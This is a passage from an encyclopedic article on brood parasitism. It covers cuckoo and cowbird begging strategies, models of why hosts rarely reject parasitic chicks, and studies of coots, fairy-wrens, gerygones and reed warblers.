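Any sound from the loudspeaker might have had this effect, so the researchers tested different recordings at nests with natural warbler broods. The calls of a single warbler chick made no difference, but those of a cuckoo chick or a whole warbler brood led the parents to bring more food. This also showed that warblers can work harder than they usually do to feed an ordinary brood.

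### How calling makes up for a single gape

Davies, Kilner and Noble first described the cuckoo's calls as mimicry of a brood. A year later, Kilner and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo was exploiting the way hosts respond to begging rather than reproducing a brood's whole display. A cuckoo has only one gape, so its visual display is weaker than a brood's. It gets as much food as a brood only because it calls faster. If it copied the sound of a brood exactly, it would probably get too little food.

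As a simple hypothetical example, suppose that parents add the gape area, measured in warbler gapes, to the number of calls per second and bring food in proportion to the total, and that a cuckoo's gape has twice the area of a warbler chick's.

| Begging birds | Gape area | Calls per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brood of four warblers | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Cuckoo | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Cuckoo calling no faster than a brood | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

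The call rates are real, but the gape area and the equal weighting were chosen to make the first two totals match. Under this rule, a cuckoo that called no faster than a brood would get about a quarter less food. The true relation must be more complicated. The rule also predicts that a blackbird chick with a gape as large as the cuckoo's would get more than twice as much food as one warbler chick, but the warblers fed the two at similar rates.

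A cuckoo has another reason to sound like several chicks rather than one extremely hungry chick. Parents gain nothing by bringing a chick more food than it can use, so selection would not favour parents that did this, however hard the chick begged. Because four chicks can use more food than one, a cuckoo can get more by triggering the parents' response to a brood.

Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested other explanations for the rapid calling. The cuckoos' begging varied with hunger and served only to get food, which counts against the idea that it stops hosts from rejecting the chick. Cuckoos also grew at about the same rate as four reed warblers combined, and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size, which counts against the idea that a cuckoo calls rapidly because it needs more food than a brood does.

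Cuckoos might also call fast because they are greedier than warbler chicks. A warbler chick that exhausts its parents may end up with fewer future siblings, whereas a cuckoo is unrelated to any young its hosts might have later. Cuckoos demanded more food than warbler broods relative to one measure of need, but not relative to another. The evidence better supports the explanation that cuckoos call fast to make up for having only a single gape, though greed may contribute.

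Honeyguide chicks seem to use a similar method to cuckoo chicks, although the two groups became parasitic independently. They kill the host's young with hooks on their bills and then grow up alone. Davies cites a report that greater honeyguide chicks sound like several young birds. A greater honeyguide chick gets as much food as a whole brood of its host, the little bee-eater, and a lesser honeyguide chick gets as much as a whole brood of black-collared barbets, its host.

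### False gapes on a hawk-cuckoo's wings

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo also evicts its nestmates, and its lone chick would likewise attract less food than a brood. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe how the chick compensates by simulating extra gapes with gape-coloured patches on its wings. It raises and shakes a wing almost every time a parent brings food. Like the common cuckoo's calls, the display depends on hunger. Rivers (2007) reports that Tanaka and Ueda found chicks used it more as the time between feeding visits grew longer.

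Hosts seem to mistake the yellow wing patch of a Horsfield's hawk cuckoo chick for a mouth. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) saw parents try to put food on the patch instead of in the chick's mouth (*Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*). When the researchers covered the patches with black paint, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The painted chicks could still raise and shake their wings, so the movement alone was less effective.

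The researchers told Live Science that the patches do not look very much like open mouths, but the nest is fairly dark. A rough copy may be good enough there, especially when the parent also sees a real gape and only has to overestimate the number of mouths.

### Calls that fit the host

Different hosts' chicks beg differently, so a call that works well in one nest may work less well in another. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the begging calls of reed warblers, great reed warblers, dunnocks and meadow pipits with those of the common cuckoo chicks raised in their nests. The structure of the notes differed among the four hosts but not among their cuckoos. Cuckoos in dunnock nests did call faster than those in reed warbler nests, even though both grew at the same rate and so presumably needed similar amounts of food.

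A young cuckoo may learn which call rate works on its hosts, rather than inherit the right rate for its mother's usual host. Tian and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Joah Madden and Davies, which found that a difference in calls between gentes (cuckoo lineages that specialise in different hosts) develops through experience and increases how much food hosts bring.

Learning is easier to see in Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose main host is the superb fairy-wren. In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008) moved cuckoo eggs into the nests of a secondary host. All the cuckoo chicks began with the call of their primary host, including those that had never heard it. In the new nests, their calls became more variable and soon resembled those of the secondary host's chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine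 birds* identifies this host as the buff-rumped thornbill and notes that the calls changed in length and pitch range.

Langmore and colleagues conclude that the host parents shaped the calls. A chick probably tries out variations and repeats those that bring food. This flexibility could let a bronze-cuckoo survive with more than one host, and the researchers suggest that it weakens selection for separate host-specific lines. A cuckoo egg cannot adjust in this way, because its colour is fixed by the time the host sees it.

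Many parasitic chicks beg with calls that resemble those of the host's own chicks. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Gabriel Jamie and Kilner that found some resemblance in more than half of the parasitic species whose begging calls had been described. The resemblance had evolved in at least six of the seven groups of parasitic birds. A similar call could make the host mistake the parasite for its own chick, or it could simply suit the way the host responds to begging, and these two effects are hard to tell apart.

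Redondo and colleagues compared the calls of young Levaillant's cuckoos with those of their hosts, groups of babblers that feed the cuckoos for several weeks after they leave the nest. For cuckoos living with brown babblers, a statistical classifier matched 91% of the calls given between feeds most closely to brown babbler calls. Their calls during feeding showed no such match, and cuckoos living with another host, the blackcap babbler, showed little match overall. The researchers suggest that the calls between feeds help a cuckoo gain acceptance in the group, while a more general call is enough once food arrives. The analysis counted each call separately even when many came from the same bird, so the 91% describes those particular cuckoos better than the whole species.

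### Cowbirds and competition for food

A cowbird chick usually has host chicks beside it, so the parents already see several gapes and hear several voices. It must get a large enough share of the food they bring. Biologists have disagreed about whether cowbirds do this by outcompeting the host chicks or by giving an exaggerated display that parents prefer.

Lichtenstein and Sealy (1998), in *Nestling competition, rather than supernormal stimulus, explains the success*, studied brown-headed cowbird chicks in yellow warbler nests. The cowbirds begged more intensely than the warbler chicks and got most of the food. How high a chick reached mattered most. When a cowbird and a warbler reached the same height, the cowbird was no more likely to be fed. The parents apparently fed the nearest mouth, which was usually the larger cowbird's.

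Donald Dearborn's work with indigo buntings also suggests that cowbird chicks get more food because they are bigger. Cowbirds got more than twice as much food as bunting chicks in the same nests. To separate the effect of size from that of species, Dearborn moved six-day-old buntings, which are as big as two-day-old cowbirds, into nests with two-day-old buntings. The older buntings got more food than their smaller nestmates and about as much as cowbirds of their own size. But cowbirds also begged during more of the parents' visits than their nestmates did, and they started sooner and stopped later, so Dearborn and Lichtenstein think persistence may add to the advantage of size.

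Strong neck muscles help cowbird chicks hold their heads up longer than prothonotary warbler chicks can. When Nick Antonson's team anaesthetised chicks of both species and stimulated these muscles directly, the warblers' muscles tired four times faster. According to Audubon, parents often take a moment to choose which chick to feed, so a cowbird can get the food because its head is still up after the others have dropped theirs. This exaggerated begging works through competition between chicks and does not require parents to prefer a cowbird.

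Parasitism may not be why cowbirds evolved intense begging. Rivers (2013) found equally exaggerated begging in a close relative that raises its own young. Hunger may also explain some of the intensity. When Gabriela Lichtenstein controlled how much food chicks had received, brown-headed cowbirds begged no more intensely than yellow warblers.

A cowbird can lose its advantage beside a larger nestmate. Lichtenstein filmed nests in which one shiny cowbird chick was raised with one rufous-bellied thrush chick about twice its weight. The cowbirds begged more intensely than the thrushes at every level of hunger she tested, yet they starved in 69% of the parasitised broods. When the two chicks reached the same height, parents favoured the thrush. They also took food back out of a cowbird's mouth if their own chick began to beg, so cowbirds swallowed only 54% of the items they were offered. The parents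 may have discriminated against the cowbird's appearance, its small size or both.

Rivers (2007) found that brown-headed cowbirds got the most food beside hosts of intermediate size, not small ones. The University of Illinois reports that a cowbird in a prothonotary warbler nest did better with two warbler chicks than with four or none. If it hatched among four, either it died or the number of warblers fell, usually to two. Host chicks help attract food but also eat some of it, so a few can be more useful to a cowbird than many. In indigo bunting nests, however, the number of bunting chicks had no effect on how fast cowbirds grew, although a second cowbird slowed their growth markedly.

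A large chick may also change the kind of food that parents bring. *Brood parasites may use gape size constraints to exploit provisioning rules* (2012) describes an experiment that put a great tit chick among smaller blue tits. The parents brought larger prey but did not visit more often. They often offered a large item to a small chick and then took it away, and they had first offered 17% of the great tit's prey to a blue tit. A chick with a bigger mouth can therefore get food that the host's own young cannot swallow.

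### Great spotted cuckoos and magpies

Great spotted cuckoo chicks share the nest with host young, usually magpies. When Tomás Redondo deprived cuckoo and magpie chicks of food equally, the cuckoos begged significantly more. In the nest, cuckoos usually outcompete the magpie chicks. Davies cites evidence that magpie parents preferentially feed cuckoo chicks, perhaps because the cuckoos' gapes are supernormal stimuli.

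The advantage does not last if magpie young survive alongside the cuckoo. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and colleagues (2014), in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, report that cuckoos from mixed broods got food less often after leaving the nest than those from broods without magpies. Some cuckoos find new carers. The researchers caught fledglings about 40 days old and released them an average of seven kilometres away, where they survived. Nobody has seen a great spotted cuckoo of this age feed itself, so other magpies presumably fed them.

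The researchers set out a stuffed cuckoo fledgling and played begging calls beside it to find out which magpies would feed a cuckoo they had not raised. Magpies with young of their own species attacked it in most trials and never tried to feed it. Magpies already caring for cuckoos seldom attacked it and sometimes brought it food. In separate observations, every magpie that fed a cuckoo it had not raised was caring only for cuckoos.

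These results show that a cuckoo's begging is not irresistible at this age, since the same calls drew food from some magpies and attacks from others. They are weaker evidence about the gape, because the stuffed cuckoos had closed beaks.

### Whether parasitic chicks are supernormal stimuli

Reed warblers bring a young common cuckoo about as much food as they bring a brood of their own. Biologists have often suggested that the cuckoo is a supernormal stimulus, with a mouth so large and red and a voice so insistent that its hosts cannot help feeding it. The amount of food is evidence against this in reed warblers, because they should bring the cuckoo more than a natural brood if its whole display were more stimulating. The cuckoo's calls do draw a much stronger response than those of one warbler chick, but recordings of a brood were as effective as the cuckoo's calls at increasing the food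 that blackbird and thrush chicks received.

Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested mouth colour separately. They reddened the mouths of some chicks in robin, dunnock and reed warbler nests, and the parents fed these chicks no more than their normal nestmates. A lone cuckoo has no nestmates to compete with, so it matters more whether a red mouth raises the total amount of food parents bring. To test this, the researchers changed the mouth colour of whole reed warbler broods, again without effect.

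Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that earlier tests of mouth colour ignored how birds see. They used a model of bird vision to compare the gapes and wing patches of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks with the gapes of red-flanked bluetails, one of its hosts. The cuckoo's colours, especially on the wing, were more visible than the host's. They also differed in hue, mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet. Such colours would be useful in a dark nest, but the comparison does not show that a more vivid patch brings more food. The black-paint experiment did not test this either, because it compared a patch with no visible patch. The researchers call for tests of how parents respond to exaggerated colours.

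If the common cuckoo's calls are supernormal for birds in general, they should also work on species that cuckoos seldom use, and some results support this. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which red-winged blackbirds, which live outside the common cuckoo's range, made more feeding trips and brought more food in response to cuckoo calls than to cowbird calls. In another experiment, the calls of shiny cowbird chicks led both house wrens, which are hosts, and great tits, which are not, to feed more often.

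In their own experiment with barn swallows in north-east China, by contrast, males brought food less often during cuckoo calls. The researchers placed a speaker within 30 centimetres of nests that held 12- to 13-day-old swallow chicks and played each recording for an hour. Males brought less food whether the calls came from cuckoos in Oriental reed warbler nests or in swallow nests, but females did so only when the cuckoos were from warbler nests.

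The experiment has several weaknesses. The recording from a swallow nest came from one cuckoo, about 20 days old. The hour without playback always came first, so the later drop in feeding could partly reflect time or disturbance. The swallow and cuckoo recordings followed in random order, but the swallow recordings were 3.5 to 6.3 decibels louder. Neither the order nor the loudness alone can easily explain why males fed less during cuckoo calls than during both silence and swallow calls.

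Cuckoo calls may therefore stimulate swallows poorly, or the swallows may have recognised them as foreign. Even so, swallows have raised cuckoos successfully, so the calls do not completely stop them from feeding a cuckoo. The swallows in the experiments could also see their own brood, whereas a real cuckoo would be alone.

### Why host chicks do not call like cuckoos

One obstacle to a reed warbler or blackbird chick calling as rapidly as a cuckoo is that it would have to share the extra food. Suppose that faster calling brings extra food worth *B* to the nest and the caller loses *C* through effort or risk. A lone cuckoo gets all the food, so it benefits from calling faster if *B* is greater than *C*. If parents divide the food equally among four chicks, the caller gets only *B*/4 but still loses *C*, so it benefits only if *B* is greater than 4*C*. Its siblings gain without any effort.

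Kinship reduces this difference but does not remove it. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so food that goes to a sibling is worth about half as much to the caller, in evolutionary terms, as food it eats itself. The caller's benefit is then *B*/4 + ½ × 3*B*/4, or 5*B*/8, so calling faster is worthwhile if *B* is greater than 1.6*C*. But making the parents work harder may also reduce the number of young they raise later, which would harm a warbler chick but not a cuckoo, because those young would be the warbler's siblings.

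A comparison across species fits the idea that kinship restrains begging. James Briskie and colleagues, cited by Dearborn and Lichtenstein, found that chicks beg more loudly in species whose nestmates are less closely related. The pattern included birds that raise their own young but often have chicks by different fathers in one nest, so it was not just a difference between parasites and other birds.

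Frequent calling may also take less effort for a cuckoo chick because it squats to beg. Chicks with siblings have to stretch upwards to compete, which may make it harder to call quickly. This could help explain why even a lone blackbird chick in a warbler nest calls only about once a second. Blackbird chicks evolved to beg among siblings and may be unable to change their style when alone.

The sharing argument depends on how parents divide the food. A strong chick that can secure most of each delivery would gain more from calling like a cuckoo, and so might a weak one desperate for even a small share. Some ordinary chicks may therefore exaggerate their calls somewhat. To test this, researchers would have to separate the parts of begging that increase the total food from those that determine which chick gets it.

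### How hard a parasite can push its hosts

If researchers enlarge a reed warbler brood, the parents will bring food faster than they do for a cuckoo, at least for a while. A cuckoo could perhaps exploit this spare capacity by calling even more. Davies suggests that this might not benefit the cuckoo, because it would then depend on a feeding rate that the hosts have not evolved to sustain.

The cuckoo relies on the same pair for about 34 days, so even a small daily risk that they will give up or die adds up. If, to take invented numbers, the risk were 0.5% a day at the normal feeding rate and 1.5% at a higher one, the chance that the parents keep going for all 34 days would fall from 84% to 60%. To make up for this, the extra food would have to make a cuckoo whose foster parents kept going about 40% more likely to survive and breed. Nobody has shown that overworked reed warblers are more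 likely to give up or die. The cuckoo may also be unable to use much more food, though blackbird chicks of similar size grow faster.

Some hosts can sustain more than their usual effort. Indigo buntings feed broods that include a cowbird at a much higher rate than broods of only their own chicks. Yet a study cited by Dearborn and Lichtenstein found that raising a cowbird barely affected whether buntings nested again that season, survived to the next year or bred successfully then. The limit on effort may therefore be less severe for other hosts than for reed warblers raising a cuckoo, or the parasite may seldom push them close to it.

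Predators may also limit begging, because loud calls can lead them to the nest. Dearborn tested this by broadcasting calls from artificial nests. Predators tended to attack nests with cowbird calls most often, nests with the quieter, less frequent calls of indigo buntings less often, and silent nests least often. Dearborn and Lichtenstein describe this as an overall trend and acknowledge several flaws in the method. Some studies of real nests have found more predation at parasitised nests, while others have found no difference or less.

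The risk of attracting predators could still help explain why some parasites beg more intensely than others. Brown-headed cowbirds begged no more than equally hungry host chicks in a population where predators took 55% of nests, while shiny cowbirds begged more intensely than such chicks in one where predators took only 34%. With only two populations, the difference could have many other causes, including the shiny cowbirds' larger competitors. Where predators hunt by sound, a visual display such as the hawk-cuckoo's wing patch might be a safer way to ask for more food.

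## Why hosts that reject eggs rarely reject chicks

Reed warblers sometimes throw out a cuckoo egg that closely resembles their own, yet they feed a huge cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. Poor eyesight cannot explain this, because the two species' chicks differ far more than their eggs do. The cuckoo's begging calls cannot explain it either, since reed warblers also feed blackbird and thrush chicks, which call much more slowly. The warblers seem to have no rule for telling chicks apart by their looks, and the puzzle is why they have not evolved one.

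### The misimprinting model

Arnon Lotem, who worked on egg rejection in Japan's great reed warblers, proposed in 1993 that hosts rarely reject chicks because learning to recognise their own is too risky. If a bird learned what its young look like from its first brood, it could afterwards reject any chick that looked different. But if a cuckoo parasitised that first nest, the young cuckoo would evict the other eggs and chicks, leaving itself as the only chick to learn from. The bird would then misimprint on the cuckoo, and in later years it would accept cuckoos and reject its own young.

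A simplified version of Lotem's model, which ignores the cost of feeding chicks, shows when the risk is worth taking. Let *q* be the proportion of nests that cuckoos parasitise, N the value of a normal brood, and *r* what a host recovers after it rejects a cuckoo chick, for example by nesting again. In the first season learning makes no difference, because a learner accepts whatever hatches. In each later season, a host that accepts any chick expects:

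(1 − *q*)N

A learner has the right template only if its first nest escaped parasitism, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. It then gets N from a normal nest and *r* from a parasitised one. If its first nest held a cuckoo, it gets nothing from any later nest. It therefore expects:

(1 − *q*)[(1 − *q*)N + *qr*]

The learner's payoff minus the acceptor's is *q*(1 − *q*)(*r* − N), so learning does better than accepting only if *r* is greater than N. That is very unlikely with an evicting parasite, because by the time the host could reject the young cuckoo, its own brood is usually dead, and the best it can do is start again later in the season.

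More parasitism does not make learning worthwhile in this model. A learner loses a brood when its first nest contains a cuckoo and a later one does not, and benefits when the order is reversed. The two sequences are equally likely at any rate of parasitism, so the outcome depends only on whether a normal brood is worth more than a rescued one.

Eggs are safer to learn than chicks because a parasitised clutch still contains some of the host's own eggs. A host misled by such a clutch learns both types as its own. It keeps accepting cuckoo eggs but does not throw out its own, so it does as well as a host that never learned. The expected payoff of learning eggs is therefore (1 − *q*)N + *q*(1 − *q*)*r*, which is better than accepting everything whenever *r* is above zero.

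The table gives an invented example in which cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, a normal brood produces four young, and a host still raises two after rejecting an egg or a chick. The figures show the expected number of young in each later season.

| Host | First nest had no cuckoo | First nest had a cuckoo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Learns its chicks | 3.6 | 0 | 2.9 |
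| Learns its eggs | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Learning to recognize chicks should also be safer when the parasite grows up beside host young, since a misled host would again learn both types. Lotem noted that most known cases of chick discrimination involved such parasites. But these hosts also have less to gain from rejecting the parasite, because some of their own young may survive anyway.

### When raising a cuckoo is expensive

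The conclusion changes if raising chicks is costly enough. Lyu and Liang (2021), in *Parasitism is always costly to the host*, rebuilt the model with a cost *c* for raising a normal brood and *c*′ for raising a cuckoo. A host that correctly rejects a cuckoo chick gains *r* and also saves *c*′. A misimprinted host that rejects its own brood loses N but at least saves *c*. Learning to recognise chicks then pays if:

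*r* + *c*′ > N − *c*

In the example above, the two costs together would have to be worth more than two young. Lyu and Liang stress that any cost of raising a cuckoo allows learned chick recognition to evolve. But a small cost is enough only if a host that rejects a cuckoo recovers nearly the full value of a normal brood.

Peter Samaš and colleagues reported that raising a cuckoo cost reed warblers and common redstarts no more than raising their own young. They suggested that this helps explain why these hosts defend themselves so weakly. Lyu and Liang object that raising a cuckoo is still costly, since parents of a normal brood get offspring in return for their effort. They also point out that the evidence on later costs came from only 16 reed warblers recaptured the following year. The size of *c*′ therefore remains uncertain, and so does the strength of Lotem's argument for these species.

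Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, makes a different objection. Lotem assumed that recognition is learned and that first-time breeders cannot reject anything. In many host species, though, first-time breeders often reject foreign eggs, which suggests that they have an inborn template. A host with an inborn template for chicks could not learn the wrong one. The model can therefore explain why hosts do not learn to recognise chicks, but not why so few have evolved to recognise them without learning.

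### Coots that learned the wrong chicks

American coots, a common marsh bird, show that the learning errors in Lotem's model can happen. Coots raise their own young, but some also lay eggs in other coots' nests. About half the chicks in a brood starve in a typical year, so the host generally loses one of its own chicks for each foreign chick that survives. Host parents attack foreign chicks and drive most of them away, even though the chicks belong to their own species.

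Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasitic Chicks*, tested how coot parents know which chicks to attack. They took eggs from nests in British Columbia just before hatching, hatched them in incubators and gave each chick a coloured tag. On the first day, they gave some parents only their own chicks and others only foreign ones. On later days, both groups received pairs of chicks of the same age, one their own and one foreign.

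*How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* reports that the researchers took all the foreign chicks for a nest from a single clutch, so later foreign chicks were siblings of the first ones. This precaution made the result easier to interpret. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh*, chicks survived best if they arrived on the first day or were siblings of those that did. Parents that had started with foreign chicks favoured those chicks' siblings and drove off their own young.

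This way of learning seldom goes wrong in natural nests. Coots lay about nine eggs, which hatch over three to ten days, and Science News reports that the first three chicks are typically the host's own. Parasitic coots add their eggs to nests that already contain some, so their chicks hatch later. Cuckoos and cowbirds tend to hatch before the host's young, so their hosts would learn to recognize the wrong chick as their own if they followed the same rule.

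Coots also learn afresh each year, whereas Lotem assumed that a bird learns once for life. Yearly learning would spare a cuckoo's host the lifelong penalty, but it would not help the host reject cuckoos, because in any year with a cuckoo in the nest, the host would learn from the cuckoo chick. The advantage of yearly learning is unclear even for coots, since models based on the survival of chicks in these experiments did not fully explain why the birds replace their template each season.

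### Fairy-wrens and passwords

Superb fairy-wrens accept the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo but sometimes abandon its chick. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner described this as a new stage of defence that begins once cuckoos evade the hosts' defences against eggs. According to The Independent's report of Rebecca Kilner's field observations, the wrens desert 40% of parasitised nests. Deserting cannot save the female's own brood, which the cuckoo has already evicted, but it spares her weeks of feeding the cuckoo chick.

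A fairy-wren could use two kinds of evidence that a chick is a cuckoo. The first is that the chick is alone in the nest, as an evicting cuckoo always is. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a fairy-wren may have only one surviving chick of its own. The second is the sound of the chick's begging, which Grim identifies as the basis of discrimination in this species.

Fairy-wrens begin to learn part of their begging call before they hatch. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk of brood parasitism* describes this part as a password. After the chicks hatch, the parents listen for the password to decide whether to feed the brood or abandon it.

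A password avoids the main danger in Lotem's model because parents do not have to use the chick they are judging to learn which chicks to accept. The password exists before any chick hatches, so a cuckoo in the first nest cannot replace it, and first-time breeders could use the defence as well as experienced ones.

A cuckoo embryo may still be able to copy the password, since it develops in the same nest. Young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos inherit a fairy-wren call, but if passwords differ between nests, that call would match the host species and not the particular family. Similarly, a host with a distinctive egg signature can reject a well-copied egg. Adjusting its call would then help a cuckoo only if the parents kept feeding it for long enough.

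### Gerygones that throw out hatchlings

Some gerygones pick up the live cuckoo hatchling in their bill and throw it out of the nest without waiting for it to beg. Grim reviews the first two studies to document this, by Sato and colleagues and by Tokue and Ueda. Both teams filmed hosts of the little bronze-cuckoo. Before these studies, researchers had seen hosts desert parasitic chicks, underfeed them or peck them, but never remove them alive.

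Tokue and Ueda's gerygones rejected the cuckoo chick almost as soon as it hatched, before it could destroy the rest of the brood. They made no mistakes, though only a small number of nests were observed, and Sato and colleagues recorded some false rejections. Rejecting the chick early makes *r* much larger, because the host saves its current brood instead of starting a new one. Even learned recognition might then benefit the host if raising a cuckoo did it only moderate harm.

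Noh, Gloag and Langmore (2018), in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, found that large-billed gerygones compare a hatchling with a template that includes the number of down feathers, so they appear to rely on a visible feature. The birds' response also depended on whether they had encountered adult cuckoos at the nest during laying, as egg rejection does in some hosts.

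Noh and colleagues conclude that the template must be largely inborn, because learning it from the first brood would be too risky. Their conclusion is partly an inference from Lotem's theory. Grim had pointed out in 2011 that the cuckoos in the filmed nests hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents could in principle have learned from their own young first, although they had little time. Researchers could settle the question by manipulating what gerygones see in their first nests and testing the same birds later.

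Fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia have a harder time telling chicks apart by sight, because their own hatchlings have either pinkish-grey or dark brown skin and some broods contain both kinds. Attisano, Sato and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 active nests (*Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, 2018). The gerygones always accepted the eggs but ejected the cuckoo hatchlings, usually within 24 hours, and never ejected their own young.

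Researchers photographed hatchlings and compared them using a model of bird vision. The two kinds of gerygone chick differed more from each other than the cuckoo did from the kind it resembled, so a parent that relied on looks alone should make mistakes in mixed broods. The gerygones may also use smell or sound. However, well-formed begging calls usually develop only after three or four days, too late to explain such a fast response. The colour analysis included only three cuckoo chicks, so it may have missed a visual difference that the parents can use.

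### Parasitic chicks that resemble host young

If hosts reject chicks that look wrong, selection should favour parasitic chicks that look like the hosts' own. *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* reports such mimicry in three species of bronze-cuckoo. Each species' nestlings closely resemble the young of its own host, and the young of the different hosts look very different from one another. The comparison accounted for how the hosts see, so it did not depend on human judgement.

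*The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) argues that the cuckoo's chicks evolved to mimic fairy-wren chicks because fairy-wrens rejected foreign chicks. Common cuckoo chicks have not evolved to mimic their hosts' chicks, because their hosts accept any chick. Similarly, the cuckoos that use dunnocks have not evolved matching eggs, because dunnocks accept eggs unlike their own.

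Resemblance alone is weaker evidence, since Grim notes that parasite and host chicks can look alike for reasons unrelated to parasitism. Good mimicry can also hide a host's ability to reject chicks. If hosts accept every parasitic chick in a population, researchers will see no rejection until they alter a chick's appearance or introduce a different species. Some hosts that seem unable to recognise parasitic chicks may therefore have defences that their parasites have already overcome.

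### Whether rejecting eggs prevents rejecting chicks

Gerygones and superb fairy-wrens both accept cuckoo eggs in natural nests. *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (Grim, 2006) compares explanations for the rarity of chick rejection. One, which Grim calls the "rarer enemy effect", is that a successful defence against eggs removes the need for a later one. If cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests and the hosts reject 90% of cuckoo eggs, only 2% of nests will contain a cuckoo chick. A rule for rejecting chicks would then seldom be useful, and the harm from hosts mistakenly rejecting their own chicks, even at a low rate, could outweigh its benefit.

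The argument fits the gerygones well because their cuckoos' dark eggs are hard to see, so the first good chance to detect the parasite comes when it hatches. The argument fits the reed warblers of the English fens poorly. They accept most cuckoo eggs, so their egg defences have done little to make cuckoo chicks rare. Misimprinting, or too little time for an inborn template to evolve, better explains why those warblers accept cuckoo chicks.

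Gerygones may benefit from keeping a cuckoo egg until it hatches, because another cuckoo may visit the nest and remove an egg. If the nest holds two host eggs and one cuckoo egg, a visitor that took one at random would take a host egg only two times in three. Grim cites this "egg dilution" as a possible reason that hosts reject chicks but not eggs. But these cuckoos tend to take light eggs, so a dark cuckoo egg probably protects the host's paler eggs less than it would if removal were random.

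### Deserting a chick that stays too long

Reed warblers have one defence against cuckoo chicks that does not require recognising them. At a group of fish ponds in the Czech Republic, Tomáš Grim and colleagues found that the hosts deserted about 15% of young cuckoos before the chicks could leave the nest. Both parents stayed nearby but stopped bringing food, and the chicks starved. Reed warblers accept other foreign chicks, so the cuckoo's appearance probably did not cause the desertion.

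A cuckoo chick eventually needs more food than a brood of reed warblers, and it stays in the nest for about 18 days, compared with 11 or 12 for a reed warbler. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, set out to separate these two effects and to test whether the warblers desert a chick because it is alone.

Grim created reed warbler broods of one or four chicks and swapped broods that differed in age by four or five days on average. Parents given younger chicks had to feed them for longer than usual, while those given older chicks could finish sooner. In control nests, he left the chicks in place or swapped them for chicks of the same age.

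| Length of care | Nests | Nests deserted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | 30 | 0 |
| Normal | 48 | 0 |
| Prolonged, four chicks | 13 | 3 |
| Prolonged, one chick | 14 | 3 |

The warblers deserted only when care lasted longer than normal. Exhaustion cannot explain the three desertions of lone chicks, because a lone warbler chick needs less than half as much food as an ordinary brood, even when it stays for extra days. Having only one chick was not enough to trigger desertion either, since no parents deserted a lone chick when care lasted a normal time. With only six desertions in all, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of workload, but heavy demand was clearly not necessary for desertion.

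The timing of desertion in cuckoo nests is also evidence against exhaustion. A young cuckoo outgrows an average warbler brood when it is eight or nine days old, but the parents deserted cuckoos at 14.6 days on average. They deserted prolonged warbler broods earlier, after 12.1 days of care. The cuckoo's begging may have kept the parents feeding for longer, or its larger body may have let it survive longer after the feeding stopped.

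The swaps unnaturally confronted parents in the prolonged group with suddenly younger chicks. A younger brood is worth less to a parent because it is further from independence, so the change itself might have encouraged desertion. Grim replies that the parents waited three to six days before deserting, and that an equally abrupt change to older chicks caused no desertion. The delay is the better argument, because older chicks are worth more to a parent and so gave the parents less reason to desert.

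A hormone may set the time limit. In pied flycatchers, prolactin, which is associated with parental care, stays high for about 16 or 17 days after incubation begins. It then falls sharply, even when researchers have prolonged incubation and the eggs have not hatched. Nobody has shown that prolactin controls desertion in reed warblers, but the flycatcher result makes an internal timer plausible.

A time limit works whatever the chick looks or sounds like because the parent compares the length of care with how long its own young normally need. The parent does not need a template of a chick, so it cannot imprint on the wrong one. A cuckoo that looked exactly like a warbler would still be in the nest on day 14. To escape the limit, it would have to leave earlier, but Grim doubts that a cuckoo can fledge before 16 or 17 days, because its feet are still too weak to grip the reeds. It also seems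 to grow as fast as the warblers' feeding allows.

Deserting a cuckoo chick comes too late to save the host's own eggs, but it can spare the parents another week of feeding the chick in the nest and two or three weeks after it fledges. Grim found no false rejections at 78 nests with shortened or normal care, though the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. At 20% parasitism, with a normal brood worth four young, errors at that rate would cancel the benefit unless deserting a cuckoo saved effort worth at least 0.6 young. If errors are as rare as they appear, a modest saving is enough to make desertion worthwhile.

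Most cuckoos at the ponds still survived because the parents varied. Some kept feeding for as long as the chicks needed, some seemed to make them leave early, and a minority deserted. Grim thinks selection for parasite defence could spread the stricter limit, but it may first have evolved to end care at a sensible time. Comparing populations with and without cuckoos would help distinguish these explanations.

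It is also unclear how common this kind of desertion is, because few researchers have followed parasitic chicks to fledging. A study that stopped when the cuckoos were ten days old would have recorded all of Grim's deserted chicks as accepted.

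## Why many hosts accept eggs unlike their own

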